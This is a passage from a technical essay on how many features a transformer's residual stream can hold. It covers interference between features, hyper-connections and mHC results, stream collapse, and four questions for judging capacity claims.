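More importantly, the count doesn't measure how many features can be added together and still be read. Suppose Llama 2 7B did have 40 million features at one layer, along random directions. The earlier estimate for fixed inner products then allows about 29 of them to be active at once. With 2.2 billion features it allows about 24, so a roughly fifty-fold increase in the number of directions lowers the number of readable features by only about five.

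In the worst case, where all the errors have the same sign, overlaps of up to 0.0645 guarantee correct readings for only seven features at once. Guha's estimate therefore concerns how large *M* could be at one layer for a chosen tolerance, not how large *k* could be. It isn't a firm ceiling on *M*, because related features may overlap by more than ε.

### More writers than dimensions

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues expected some components to erase features because so many others compete for room in the stream. With four MLP neurons per dimension in each layer, the first half of a 50-layer model contains 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the second half contains another 100. *xHC* (2026) describes a single residual stream as "limiting the capacity of cross-layer information flow". Spelled out, the argument is:

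1. The components that write to the stream far outnumber its dimensions.
2. Each of them needs room there.
3. Room in the stream is therefore scarce.

The ratio counts all components, but the load on a given token depends on what they write there. In the 16-layer Wikipedia model that Geva and colleagues studied, the layers before the midpoint have 32 neurons per dimension. If 10% to 50% of those neurons are active, as the study found for a typical layer, there are between 3 and 16 active neurons per dimension, so the ratio stays above 1 even when inactive neurons are excluded.

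But an active neuron isn't a feature. Some of these neurons are only weakly active, and many may write along the same direction, so a hundred neurons could contribute to the value of a single feature such as "French". The weight pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found are closer to separate computations. Their model, which has a width of 768, needed about 205 of these pieces at one position to make predictions somewhat less accurate than its usual ones, and some of those pieces don't write to the stream.

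The space used at a site depends on how many features are still active there, not on how many components write to the residual stream. That number depends on feature lifetimes and erasure, which nobody has measured well. The ratio is a reason to look for scarcity, but it doesn't demonstrate that scarcity exists.

### Widening the stream

If room is scarce, a model should improve when its stream becomes wider and its layers stay the same size. *Hyper-connections*, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Hyper-Connections* (2024), make something close to this test possible. They replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, often four, which start as copies of the token's vector. At each layer, the model does the following:

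1. It adds the streams together, with a learned weight for each, to form one vector of the usual width.
2. The attention or MLP part processes that vector as usual.
3. A small matrix mixes the streams, so that each becomes a combination of all of them.
4. The model adds the layer's output to every stream, again with a weight for each.

At a width of 4,096, four streams carry 16,384 numbers per position, but each layer still reads only 4,096. The extra width can help carry features between layers without widening any layer's input. A layer can avoid interference from a stream by giving it little weight, but this doesn't separate two features in the same stream.

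The original design was unstable in large models because the mixing matrices multiply together across layers. In a model with 27 billion parameters, their product could amplify a signal by a factor of up to 3,000. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) solved this by requiring every matrix to have non-negative entries, with each row and column summing to 1, so that each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones. In practice, the largest amplification fell to about 1.6.

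Their 27-billion-parameter model with four streams reached a training loss 0.021 lower than a model with an ordinary stream. Its scores also rose on all eight benchmarks reported:

| Benchmark | Ordinary stream | Four streams (mHC) |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 43.8 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.4 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 54.3 | 57.6 |
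| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 73.7 | 74.7 |

The gains required little extra computation in the layers, although training took 6.7% longer. The result is consistent with the idea that an ordinary stream is too narrow. Xie and colleagues also switched off parts of the original hyper-connections and found that learned mixing accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 improvement in loss. They took this as evidence that exchanging information between streams is important.

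### Other explanations for the gains

Hyper-connections change how layer outputs are combined, as well as the width of the residual stream. Each layer's input is a weighted sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of earlier layers. In an ordinary transformer these weights are all 1, so later outputs gradually dilute earlier ones. With hyper-connections, a later layer can give an early output more weight, which could help even if the stream already had enough capacity.

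Zhu and colleagues had another reason for the design in 2024. They wanted to avoid a trade-off between two training problems, neither of which is a shortage of dimensions: learning signals that become too weak as they pass back through the layers, and vectors that become too similar from one layer to the next.

*Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tests the role of width more directly. It divides the existing vector into several parts instead of making additional copies, so the total width stays the same. In tests with up to 7 billion parameters, these models still performed significantly better than ones with ordinary residual connections. The researchers say that this design keeps only part of the benefit of hyper-connections, so at least some of that benefit doesn't require a wider stream, though the rest might.

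Attention Residuals, in which each layer sets its own weight on every earlier output, give a similar result. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how much computation several designs needed to reach the same loss. An ordinary model needed 1.30 times as much as mHC, 1.35 times as much as Attention Residuals, and 1.58 times as much as the paper's own design, which retrieves earlier outputs in four different ways at once.

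Qin and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary models to the dilution of early features, but their comparison can't rule out a shortage of room. Attention Residuals keep the outputs of earlier layers separate, so they also prevent features from different layers from interfering until a layer adds them together. Both designs have worked in very large models, mHC in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Attention Residuals in Kimi K3. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model with four streams, whose developers modified mHC further to prevent extreme activations.

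### When one stream does most of the work

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that in small language models with four streams, one stream supplied most of the input to the layers and received most of their output. As its vectors grew longer, they made up more of what later layers read, which reinforced the imbalance. If features were competing for room, one would expect training to spread them across the streams instead.

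To find which streams held the features, the researchers trained crosscoders on all four streams at six layers and assigned each latent to the stream in which its direction was strongest. Most latents in the earliest layers belonged to one stream, and from layer 4 onwards most belonged to another. This method may exaggerate the concentration because it assigns a feature present in several streams to only one. But the imbalance also appeared in the read and write weights and in the lengths of the vectors.

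The mixing matrices did little after the early layers. Alimaskina and colleagues trained models in which five of every six matrices left the streams unmixed. On text like the training data, the medium model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly from 26.22 to 25.93, and the large model's barely changed. But on one other collection of texts, the large model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15.

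This seems to conflict with the DeepSeek result that mixing provides most of the benefit, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Xie and colleagues tested mixing with the weights for reading and writing held fixed, so only mixing could make the streams differ. Alimaskina and colleagues left those weights free and kept every sixth mixing matrix trainable. Their models were also much smaller and used a different version of the design.

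The concentration in one stream is evidence against a severe shortage of room, but training may have failed to use the room available. The streams start as identical copies, so nothing gives them different roles. When Alimaskina and colleagues gave each copy its own learned scaling at the start, the load became more even and perplexity improved in 15 of 16 comparisons. In one large model, perplexity fell from 24.61 to 22.78. Using the streams more evenly therefore seems to help, though the scaling may also have made training easier in some other way.

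*Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) instead gives the streams separate training objectives. To show that width itself causes a gain, an experiment would have to vary only the number of dimensions and keep the freedom to reweight earlier outputs constant.

### The price of a large stock

Pham and colleagues write, "Features that are sparsely active can share dimensions with low expected interference." This is true, but it can lead to a fourth error, which they don't make. The error is to reason that silent features cause no interference, so only *k* matters and a model could add features with no downside.

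A model has to store a million new facts even if no text ever requires more than one of them at a time. At 2 bits per parameter, a million facts of 7.6 bits each take up about 3.8 million parameters.

Some component must also compute each feature. If the features follow no rule, this takes at least on the order of one parameter per feature. Reading the features takes many parameters too, because a separate linear readout needs one weight per dimension. A separate readout for each of the 40 million directions in Guha's estimate would need about 164 billion weights, more than 20 times the total in Llama 2 7B. The model must therefore share weights between readouts or leave most of those directions unused.

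If the new features join one layer's dictionary, the estimated width needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of the dictionary's size. If that dictionary grows from a million features to a billion, the width needed to keep 37 active features readable rises from 4,096 to 6,144.

Even low interference can cause errors. Shi and colleagues consider one number that must represent two independent features, each present with probability *p*. The number is the first feature minus the second, so 1 means only the first is present and −1 means only the second is. If both are present, the result is 0 and the decoder misses both, which gives an expected squared error of 2*p*². If the dimension instead represents only one feature and the other is always reported as absent, the error is *p*. Sharing is better only when each feature is present less than half the time.

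At a *p* of 1%, the error from sharing is 50 times smaller, so sharing is clearly worthwhile, though it still causes some error. In a related toy model by Scherlis and colleagues, training gives each of the most important features its own dimension, has less important ones share dimensions, and drops the least important.

### Four questions for a capacity claim

The word "capacity" causes some of this confusion. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers use in discussions of it. One, called *feature capacity*, measures how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, and the total can't exceed the width, *d*. For example, each of the three arrows at 120 degrees has two-thirds of a dimension, which adds up to the two dimensions of the plane. The number of nearly perpendicular directions, however, grows exponentially with *d*. To compare two capacity claims, a reader needs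 to ask four questions about each.

1. **Which count is it?** The number may refer to *N*, *M*, *k* or the simultaneous load. It may also refer to something other than features, such as bits, tokens or neurons.
2. **At which site?** A result for one vector doesn't apply to a whole layer's dictionary, to all token positions together or to the weights. In a model with several streams, it also matters whether the vector is the whole state or only what one layer reads.
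3. **For which decoder?** In the example of two features sharing one number, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare they are. A decoder that sets negative values to zero explains about 99% when each feature is present 1% of the time.
4. **On which inputs?** The same decoder fails whenever both features are present. A guarantee for every combination needs far more width than good performance on typical combinations, and real text may contain neither every combination nor random ones.

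Applied to claims from the literature, the questions give these answers:

| Claim | Count | Site | Decoder | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 million directions fit in Llama 2 7B (Guha) | Possible directions, relevant to *M* | Token vectors, assumed to be typical of later layers | None | None |
| 12 million latents are in use in Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | Estimate of *M* | Middle layer | Sparse autoencoder | A sample of 10 million tokens |
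| A width of order *k*² ln *M* is enough (Garg and colleagues) | *k* | One layer | Fixed linear readouts | Every combination of at most *k* features |
| A width of order *k* ln(*M*/*k*) can be enough (compressed sensing) | *k* | One vector | A search for the sparsest explanation | Every combination of at most *k* features |
| One vector can convey 1,568 tokens (Kuratov and colleagues) | Tokens | One specially optimised input vector | The whole language model | 50 book excerpts |

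Guha's estimate doesn't specify a decoder or a set of inputs, so it can't be compared with a measurement of active features, such as the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest for Gemma-2-2b.
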